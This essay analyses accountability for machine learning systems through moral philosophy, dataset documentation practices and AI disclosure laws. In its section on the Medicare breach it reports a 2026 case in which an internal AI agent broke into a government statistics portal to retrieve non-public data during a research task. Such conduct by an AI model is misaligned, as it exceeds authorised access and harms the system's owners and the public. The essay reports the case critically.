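Nadia can ask the bank for reasons, but unlike a court, regulator or parliament, she can't summon its managers, press them when an answer is vague, or penalise the bank if the answers are poor. People also call a company "accountable" when it has to answer to a body like this, but Watson and Shoemaker use the word in a different sense.

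### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines this institutional kind of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be anything from a parliament or an audit office to a single journalist.

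The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information counts as accountability only if a particular forum examines it. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they only have to be possible, so a forum that examines someone's conduct and approves of it has still held them to account.

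Part of this is close to answerability, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses that word for the step in which the actor gives its reasons. The consequences resemble Watson's sanctions. But the relationship Bovens describes doesn't require anyone to feel anything or be at fault. A regulator can fine a company without resenting it, and an auditor can question a department that spent its money properly. Conversely, the melanoma patient can hold a callous manager accountable in the moral sense, by being angry, even if no forum hears about the case.

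Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. A company with this virtue may answer frankly when it doesn't have to, but its customers can't count on that.

Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum connect the institutional sense to the moral one in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They take four questions from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Bovens's model doesn't settle the answers, so they turn to moral philosophy. People who caused harm by acting wrongly almost always belong among the actors, and the people they harmed almost always belong in the forum or should be represented there. The actors can also include people who did nothing wrong, such as a company officer who is in the best position to explain.

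Their account of moral responsibility covers less than Shoemaker's. They describe Watson's attributability as a link between an actor and an outcome, which leaves out character, the main point of Watson's idea. They also tie accountability closely to blame, following Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), an earlier paper by one of them. On that view, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm that was their fault. A company that could show it wasn't at fault would then have nothing to answer for, whereas on Kiener's theory it might still owe its victims a great deal.

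Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability, all of which machine learning has changed: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

### Many hands

A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. There were software errors, but also inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* also lists a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier models had. The engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

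Nissenbaum saw this problem at several levels. Often nobody in a company is in charge of every decision about a program. Different teams write different parts, and some parts come from outside the company. The program also has to work with other programs, and with hardware that may fail in its own ways.

In machine learning, a company can also take a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to its own purpose, so its system builds on a part that many other people made. Cooper and colleagues point out that the original developer designs such a model for general use, while the company that adapts it has one particular use in mind. If the melanoma classifier had been built this way, and neither company had checked how well the model worked on dark skin, the developer could say that it never claimed the model could diagnose cancer, and the company that adapted it could say that it had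 relied on experts.

Neither excuse is very good. The first company should have stated the limits of what it had tested. The second decided to use the model on patients, and it could have run its own tests without knowing anything about how the first company trained it. (Datasets pass from hand to hand in much the same way.)

It can also be unclear who is owed an account. If a skin cancer classifier works badly on dark skin, every patient with dark skin faces a higher risk, but only some are harmed. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the developer should answer to the whole group or only to the patients it harmed, and leave the question open. Both seem to have a claim. Anyone exposed to the risk can ask why the developer thought it acceptable, and a patient whose cancer went undetected can also expect somebody to acknowledge that failure.

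The problem of many hands mostly hinders answerability. Each person can give reasons for their own part, but perhaps nobody has reasons for the combination. The problem also leaves the patient's anger without a clear target. It makes each person's responsibility hard to trace but, if Kiener is right about the two assassins, doesn't reduce it. Cooper and colleagues regard the tracing as a solvable technical problem. They recommend auditing each stage of development separately, rather than auditing the whole process at once or waiting until something has gone wrong.

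Bovens describes four ways a forum can call an organisation to account. It can treat the organisation as a single actor. It can question the person at the top, who then questions the people below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is hard to defend except in small bodies such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which he considers by far the fairest.

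Whom a forum holds to account should depend on what it wants. A chief executive who joined a week ago can properly explain what the company did and commit it to paying compensation, but it would be unfair to resent her for what an engineer did three years earlier. Blame therefore requires assessing each person individually, even though this is slow.

### "Bugs" and expected errors

In 1996, Nissenbaum complained that software developers treated bugs as a natural hazard for which no one was to blame. Sometimes they were right, since nobody can write a large program without mistakes. But a type of error stops being unavoidable once good tools exist for catching it, and failing to catch it is then careless.

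Machine learning makes the excuse that errors are unavoidable even more plausible, because a model that works from statistical patterns will get some cases wrong however well its developers do their jobs. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94%. If hospitals use it on 10,000 photographs, the developer should expect about 600 mistakes. When a patient complains about one of them, the developer can reply that the classifier is working as promised.

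People chose to sell a cancer classifier that was wrong 6% of the time. A patient can ask them why they thought 94% accuracy was good enough, how many of the errors were missed cancers rather than false alarms, and whether errors were more likely for some patients than for others.

The excuse also covers a narrower range of results than it might seem to. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the number of them will typically vary from 600 by about

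√(10,000 × 0.94 × 0.06) ≈ 24

So 630 mistakes could easily be due to chance. If there were 900, the excess would be more than 12 times the typical variation, too large to believably attribute to chance. Perhaps the hospitals' patients differ from the people in the test images, and somebody should have been watching for that.

Some errors come from a false assumption behind the system, not from statistics. Cooper and colleagues mention programs meant to identify criminals from their physical characteristics. When such a program labels an innocent man a criminal, calling the result a bug would be misleading, because the mistake was assuming that a face shows whether someone is a criminal.

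Blaming a bug is mainly a barrier to moral accountability, because it presents a possible slight as an accident, and anger doesn't fit a real accident. On Kiener's theory, though, a developer who proves that an error was unavoidable has given only part of an answer.

Some evidence suggests that people can weaken this barrier. According to Cooper and colleagues, many researchers began designing training methods to correct for biased data, and came to expect the same of others, rather than dismissing discriminatory results as unavoidable.

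### Blaming the computer

When a computer takes over a person's job, people can easily blame the computer for mistakes they would once have blamed on the person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. She thought that people who find one explanation for an injury are less likely to look for others.

Agents that write apologies make the temptation stronger, but Cooper and colleagues also describe less obvious forms of it. Northpointe sold a program that estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. When critics accused the program of racial bias, the company answered that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the program showed no bias. Defendants are still entitled to ask why the company preferred that definition, since the incompatibility explains only why it couldn't satisfy all of them.

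Developers can also use randomness as an excuse. Training usually involves shuffling the examples, and research cited by Cooper and colleagues found that changing their order alone could make a surprising difference to how well a model detected tumours. A developer might say that a hospital was unlucky with its model, but developers who know about this effect can train the model several times and compare the results, so selling the first one they get is their decision.

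Scapegoating the computer diverts both answerability and moral accountability away from people. The public directs its questions and anger at a system that may not have weighed any reasons and probably can't acknowledge anyone's suffering, and doesn't ask the people who had reasons to explain them.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes a person takes the blame for what a machine did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues think that, in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, claims that drivers misused the feature have obscured the company's responsibility.

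One of the Therac-25's operators could easily have been in this position. She testified that the machine kept showing her cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. She got used to ignoring them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. She does have something to explain, but the manufacturer designed the messages. If the hospital had only dismissed her, the next operator would have seen the same ones.

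Rules that require human oversight can make this worse if nobody checks what the human is able to do. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to confirm every result from the classifier, but allows her two minutes per patient and never tells her about the problem with dark skin. The decision is formally hers, but she has neither the time nor the information to disagree. Watson's point about fairness implies that sanctioning her would be unfair, because she had no reasonable opportunity to do better. Her colleagues can still ask what she saw and why she accepted the result, and her answer may be the best evidence of what was wrong with the procedure.

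### Can a company have character, judgement or regard?

Forums often question the company rather than anyone in it. Bovens sees this as a practical device that saves a court from working out which official did what. Whether a company can be responsible in the ways a person can is a separate question.

Judgement is the most promising of the three. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have a view that most of its members reject. For example, three managers deciding whether to sell the classifier might agree that the company should sell only if it has tested the classifier adequately and hospitals will follow the instructions.

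| | Adequate testing? | Hospitals will follow instructions? | Sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's procedure is to vote on each of the two conditions and act on the results, it will sell, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Anyone who asks why will have to be given the company's reasons, since most of the managers' own reasons are against selling. A company with a review process that can stop a sale can also take account of reasons against what it wants to do, as Shoemaker requires. So it makes sense to call a company answerable, as long as its procedures actually influence what it does.

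Whether an organisation can have a character is more doubtful, because cares, in Shoemaker's sense, are emotional dispositions, and a company has none apart from those of the people in it. Still, organisations have habits that outlast their staff. New members conform to existing practices and often leave before anyone can tell whether their own ideas worked, so the organisation's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A company can be reckless in this way even if few of its employees are. Its policies and budgets are also reasonable evidence of what it is committed to.

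Regard is the hardest quality for an organisation to have. A company can design its procedures to take patients' interests into account or to ignore them, and patients will reasonably feel the difference. But it can't come to feel what a patient feels, so on Shoemaker's theory it isn't a fitting target of anger, though the people who run it may be. A company's apology means something when the people who approved it understand what the company did to someone and can change how it acts.

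### Ownership without liability

Nissenbaum's last barrier was that software companies claimed ever stronger rights over their products while refusing to be liable for them, often in licence terms that customers accepted just by opening the package. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern today. Companies cite trade secrets when outsiders ask to audit their systems, and treat data that passes through their servers as their own without being clearly liable for losing it. This barrier prevents institutional accountability by removing the consequences but, unlike the other barriers, doesn't affect the facts about who is to blame.

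Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms with many contributors, so that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm bears the cost of bad luck, instead of the victim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, moves some way in this direction. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and no company can use contract terms to avoid liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex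 that proving it would be excessively difficult.

The directive is therefore aimed at more than one of Nissenbaum's barriers, but it has limits. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a single missed melanoma wouldn't prove that a well-tested classifier was defective. People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help Nadia.

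A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue people and organisations for faults in how they developed or used AI. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who wants to sue a hospital for using a classifier carelessly must therefore rely mostly on national law.

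California law directly limits organisations' ability to blame their AI systems for harm. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the fault.

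Victims also can't sue unless they know that something happened. Incident-reporting laws are meant to ensure that at least one forum finds out. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027.

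### The Medicare breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how much accountability depends on when a forum finds out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

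Most of the following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date (2026) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
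| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia notices the email |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 23 September | 96 | The Prime Minister tells the public |
| 6 October | 109 | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee |

For almost three months there was no accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum knew about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't sent its email.

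The email was only a small step towards an account. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. An outside researcher might report a weakness in somebody else's website in the same way, and the wording emphasises the portal rather than what OpenAI's agent had done to it. The company did offer to brief the agency and provide evidence.

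OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had known of the suspected breaches since mid-August but had wanted time to investigate so that it could give the government a full account. Kwon told the committee the same a week later, and added that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Answerability worked much as it should here, because he gave the company's reason for waiting and then accepted that it wasn't good enough. Wanting to get the facts straight can justify delaying a full report, but it doesn't justify saying nothing for a month while the portal remained open to other intruders.

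The delay is also better grounds for anger than the breach, because people at OpenAI decided to wait, while nobody has shown that anyone there meant the agent to break in.

The government's cybersecurity staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nothing about it for nine days. The messages became public because a senator asked for them and a minister had to produce them. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which the same people can be a forum for those below them and actors answerable to those above. In this case, ministers who had been demanding explanations from OpenAI now owed one to parliament.

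The reporting laws in the United States might not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably didn't include this breach. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the portal's Australian owners. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider making it mandatory to report both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by set deadlines. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome such a rule.

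The consequences of this breach have been mostly informal so far. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't report incidents quickly. The Prime Minister gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prosecutors would then have to show what the company could reasonably have done to prevent the break-in, but they would not have to find an employee who intended it or argue about what the agent intended.

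## Who answers for a dataset?

Anyone who investigates the missed melanoma will eventually ask why the classifier learned from so few pictures of dark skin. The company may not know. If the curator has left and nobody wrote down how the team chose the images, there may be no one who can answer.

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google argue in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021) that datasets often have this problem. They see datasets as infrastructure, which people rely on without noticing until it fails. Machine learning researchers win prizes for new algorithms, but people who collect, clean and label data get little credit, so they have little reason to document what they did. Outsiders then can't see how much judgement the work required, and continue to undervalue it. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from software engineering, in which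 teams write down what a program is for, how they will build it and how they tested it.

### Regard and judgement on paper

Hutchinson and colleagues adopt Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. They mostly leave aside attributability, which concerns character, and ask only that people can see who is responsible in this sense and whether those responsible have a history of trustworthy work. But they think developers can and should keep written accounts of their evaluative decisions and of their regard for others.

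Decisions are easier to record. On Shoemaker's theory, answerability requires comparing the option a team chose with the ones it rejected. A critic can make that comparison if the team documents the rejected options and its reasons.

Regard is harder to record because, for Shoemaker, it is a way of perceiving people. A team can record that it consulted patients, but a callous manager could hold the same meetings just to fill in the form. Records are better evidence of poor regard than of good regard. If a file shows that someone warned the team about a danger to patients and the team didn't discuss it, that counts heavily against the team.

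Leaving out character makes sense when the subject is one dataset, since a single careless choice may be weak evidence of what a person is like, but files from several projects might show a pattern.

The paper also uses accountability in the institutional sense, but deals almost entirely with the first step, in which an actor gives information to a forum. Hutchinson and colleagues say good records are necessary but not sufficient for accountability. They don't specify which forum should read the records or what it should do to a company whose records are bad.

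### Five documents

Hutchinson and colleagues divide the making of a dataset into five stages. Each stage produces a document with a named owner:

| Document | What it records | Owner and contributors | What someone can ask later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, what it is for and what it isn't for | Requirements owner; stakeholders; reviewer | What did you intend, and whom did you consult? |
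| Design document | How the team plans to meet the requirements, with its assumptions and trade-offs | Design owner; subject experts; reviewer | Why did you do it this way? |
| Implementation diary | What happened during collection and labelling, and why | Implementation owner; people who create or label the data | Why did you depart from the plan? |
| Testing report | Whether the data meets the requirements, and what harm it might do | Data scientist; adversarial tester | What did you know before anyone used it? |
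| Maintenance plan | How people will find and fix errors and out-of-date data | Maintainer; funder; people who report or contest errors | Who should have corrected this? |

The team should write the requirements before the design. Otherwise, Hutchinson and colleagues warn, people tend to adjust the requirements to fit data they already have. They also suggest that whoever writes the design document consider which questions they would dread being asked.

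The diary is most useful for recording a team's reasons, because computer logs can often show later what the team did but not why. The testing report covers tests that check the data against the requirements and tests in which someone looks for ways the data could cause harm, much as a security expert tries to break into a system. It also has a place for untested requirements, with an explanation for each.

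A team is most likely to neglect the maintenance plan, because money for creating a dataset is usually easier to find than money for maintaining it. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that a team can't afford to create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained.

### A file for the skin-lesion classifier

Suppose the company in the melanoma case had kept these documents, and they included the following entries:

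| Document | Owner | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Product manager | For adults with a suspicious mole. Must include at least 500 melanomas on dark skin. Consulted four dermatologists and no patients. |
| Design | Data curator | Combine three public collections, 12,000 images in all, about 600 of them of dark skin. Photographing new patients would take 18 months. |
| Diary | Contractor's team leader | 12 March: labellers disagree about 210 of the 600 images of dark skin. Told them to choose "benign" when unsure, so that we meet the deadline. |
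| Testing | Data scientist | Overall accuracy 95%: pass. Melanomas on dark skin: not tested, because the test images include only nine. |
| Maintenance | Not yet decided | Hospitals can report errors by email. Budget for one year. |

An investigator can now ask the curator why 18 months was too long to wait, and whether anyone told the product manager that 600 images of dark skin were very unlikely to include 500 melanomas. The investigator can also ask the product manager why the company sold the classifier without meeting its own requirement.

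The contractor's team leader has to explain the instruction to choose "benign", which risked teaching the classifier to miss cancers to avoid false alarms. They could have asked a dermatologist or left the doubtful images out. The entry may be evidence of bad judgement about which mistake was worse. If the team leader thought only about the deadline, it is also evidence of poor regard for patients.

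The data scientist has a better answer, because nine melanomas were too few to test the classifier properly and they reported the gap. A classifier that missed one melanoma in five would still catch all nine about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so even a perfect result would have shown little. The person who approved the sale has to explain why they went ahead despite the reported gap.

The file also helps with the knowledge condition, because whoever fills in a form with a space for untested requirements has to think about them. A manager who signs the report and sells the classifier anyway can't easily claim not to have known.

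These entries show the investigator whom to ask, but they don't prove that anyone deserves blame. The curator, for example, may have argued for new photographs and lost, without recording the argument.

### Blaming the data

Hutchinson and colleagues apply three of Nissenbaum's four barriers to datasets. The problem of many hands is often severe, because a team may take data from other companies or the open web without knowing who labelled it. Their remedy is to divide the work into stages and give each an owner.

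This helps with tracing but doesn't ensure that the stages fit together. In the invented file, the product manager set a reasonable requirement and the curator made a plan that could not meet it. If each owner answers only for one document, nobody has to answer for the mismatch. The requirements template includes a grid for people to sign, and the company could use a similar one to require one person to approve the whole file before release.

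The second barrier, "bugs", becomes "unintended artifacts", such as misleading patterns in the data. People can call a problem unintended only if they know what the team intended, which is one reason to write intentions down. Hutchinson and colleagues also advise treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", so that people who want to use it must show that it is suitable.

The third barrier, the computer as scapegoat, becomes "data as scapegoat" when a developer says that a model merely learned what was in the data, as though nobody had chosen it. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a study of predictive policing, in which programs forecast crime from police records. The study found that the records reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt policing. A police force can't excuse the forecasts by blaming the records, because its officers produced the records and someone decided they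 were a good enough guide to crime.

The excuse is particularly tempting when data comes from an existing system's logs or from another AI model, since no person seems to have made it. Hutchinson and colleagues want developers to document and justify the decision to use such data. If the skin-lesion company had filled its gap with computer-generated pictures of melanoma on dark skin, someone would have had to explain why they expected the pictures to be realistic.

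They set aside Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability, as beyond the scope of their paper. A company could therefore follow all their advice, have records showing that it was careless, and still not be legally liable to the people it harmed.

### What labellers can answer for

In the framework, labellers contribute to the diary, and the design document should state who they are and how the company will train them. This matters because a label is somebody's judgement, though companies often treat it as a plain fact about an image.

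A labeller can usually explain why they called a lesion benign, and say what instructions they had and whether they felt sure. They may also have noticed problems that nobody else saw, such as how hard it was to recognise melanoma on dark skin. If a labeller clicked at random to finish early, others can criticise their judgement and perhaps resent their lack of concern for patients.

But labellers can't answer for decisions they had no part in. In the invented case, they didn't choose the collections, set the deadline or decide that every image had to be either "benign" or "suspicious". They may not have known that the images were for a medical product. A labeller who followed the instruction to choose "benign" did contribute to the missed cancer, and on Kiener's theory might have to answer for it if they had an obligation to guard against such harm. A labeller whose employer never told them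 what the labels were for probably didn't have that obligation. By Watson's standard, sanctioning them would also be unfair if they would have lost their job for refusing the instruction.

Keeping labellers anonymous may protect them from unfair blame, but it also prevents anyone from asking them what they noticed. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest recording in the dataset where each label came from. The company could have done this with a code for each labeller, and could have kept conflicting labels instead of reducing them to one. Later users could then have seen that the 210 images were disputed and decided for themselves whether to trust their labels.

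### How much do people document?

Few datasets have anything like this documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. Very few had more than half of the information the study looked for.

Hugging Face, which attaches a standard form called a Dataset Card to each dataset, had the highest average and hosted the three best-documented datasets. But the differences between the sites were small, so a standard form doesn't seem to be enough to make people fill it in. None of the datasets from OpenML or UCI had been updated since the start of 2021.

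This kind of audit checks whether information is present, so a dataset could score well even if its documentation is false or useless. It could also score badly although its makers kept careful private records. Still, someone who downloads a dataset usually has only the public documentation to judge it by.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Even when a dataset's makers decide that nobody should use it, their decision may have little effect. Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, included offensive images and derogatory category names, and its makers removed it from public access. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) contrasts this with the Boston house prices dataset, which remains available so that researchers can check old results and study its social bias, though they are advised not to use it for anything else.

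People may keep using a flawed dataset if it stays online. Taking it down reduces its use, but outsiders can then no longer examine what was wrong with it and question its makers. The makers should at least explain their decision. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) finds that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that makers often give neither a reason nor an instruction to stop using it. Withdrawn datasets continue to appear in peer-reviewed papers.

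*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked at seven withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs. An earlier study had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. By December 2022, the number had fallen to four. The drop is encouraging, but a search of public code can't detect copies that companies use privately.

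Scientific papers have a similar problem, even though journals can formally retract them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. In health and biology the share is almost half. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A curator could find most of these papers by checking the public index OpenAlex, which contained 397 papers from another sample of retracted papers and flagged 392 of them.

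Hutchinson and colleagues point out that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once it has been shared. They therefore recommend tightly controlling sharing whenever people may need to contest what the data contains. Those who hold copies also have duties. If the makers of one of the three skin-lesion collections withdrew it because of bad labels, the company would need someone whose job was to notice. Nobody has that job, because the entry in the company's maintenance plan is "not yet decided".

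### What the EU requires developers to publish

These documents are voluntary, so lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to require some disclosure. Neither law below covers the skin-lesion classifier, because the EU rule applies to general-purpose models and California's applies to generative AI.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

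They must use the official template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template has sections for public and private datasets, material from websites, users' data and synthetic data. Developers must also describe how they respect copyright holders' objections to data mining and how they remove illegal content. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for letting developers give the size of their data in broad ranges instead of precise figures.

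Compliance began slowly. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each summary on transparency (how clear and complete it was) and usefulness (whether people could find it, understand it and act on it). In the Phi-4 document, the response to a question about training on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

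More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. By early December 2026, the tracker on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which uses the same method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Its grades include these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
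| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the method also counts optional information. Some developers also have an easier task because they have less to disclose. Bria, for instance, says it trained only on licensed data.

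The omissions are more informative than the grades. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), when enforcement began, no developer had named the websites it collected data from, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. Some wrote that they "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether they did.

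Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Developers that don't comply risk fines. So the EU summaries have a forum in Bovens's sense, though it has only begun its work.

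### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, it covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, so a business that retrains somebody else's model may have to comply too. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

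The summary must address 12 categories of information, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level". Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, says the law's text doesn't set a specific penalty for developers who ignore it.

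OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published summaries by the deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's early summaries as general, with little about particular datasets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her which sources to check and when xAI collected the data, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

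xAI has sued to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, summarises its argument that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

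### Paperwork instead of accountability

Critics worry that disclosure can take the place of accountability. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) argues that rules about the contents of datasets fail to reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shape AI systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares such rules to nutrition labels and says that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

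The criticism is right about public summaries, because even an excellent one mainly lists what went into the dataset. In the skin-lesion case, a summary might name the three collections and give their approximate size, but it wouldn't show that the product manager had asked for 500 melanomas on dark skin, or that a team leader had told labellers to choose "benign" when unsure.

The documents that Hutchinson and colleagues propose record reasons, but they can also become a formality. A team might write them after finishing the work, to make hasty decisions look considered. A company might also use a named owner as a scapegoat, like the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. For example, it could fire the data scientist who reported a missing test and keep the executive who ignored the report.

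A company can reduce the second danger by giving owners the authority to stop a release and requiring anyone who overrules them to sign the decision. The first danger is harder to remove, but a forum can compare the file with the data. Anyone with access to the 12,000 images could count how many show dark skin. If the count doesn't match the file, the forum has found either a serious mistake or a lie, and it can ask the person who wrote the entry which it was.

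Companies don't have to publish everything for this to work. Some records contain trade secrets or information about patients, and few members of the public would read them. A regulator can demand only records that exist, so a duty to write down reasons when making a decision may matter more than a duty to publish them. The AI Office can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, but Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* that developers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions they made. She proposes a public list of types of choice, which would make developers' choices visible without dictating them.

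The diary entry of 12 March would probably be more useful to the melanoma patient than any public summary. To get it, the patient would need a court or regulator that could make the contractor hand over the diary.

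## Does tracing an output to its training data show who is responsible?

An investigator who couldn't get the diary might instead start from the patient's photograph and try to work out which of the 12,000 training images led the classifier to label it "benign". Researchers call this training data attribution. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe it as finding the training examples "most responsible" for a prediction. They don't mean "responsible" in the moral sense, so finding those images wouldn't by itself show who is morally responsible for the label.

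### Taking an example away

The most direct way to measure an image's effect is to remove it, train the classifier again and see what changes. If the new classifier gives the patient's lesion a higher probability of cancer, the image contributed to the mistake. Testing every image this way would mean training 12,000 more classifiers, and testing every document is infeasible for a language model trained on billions of them.

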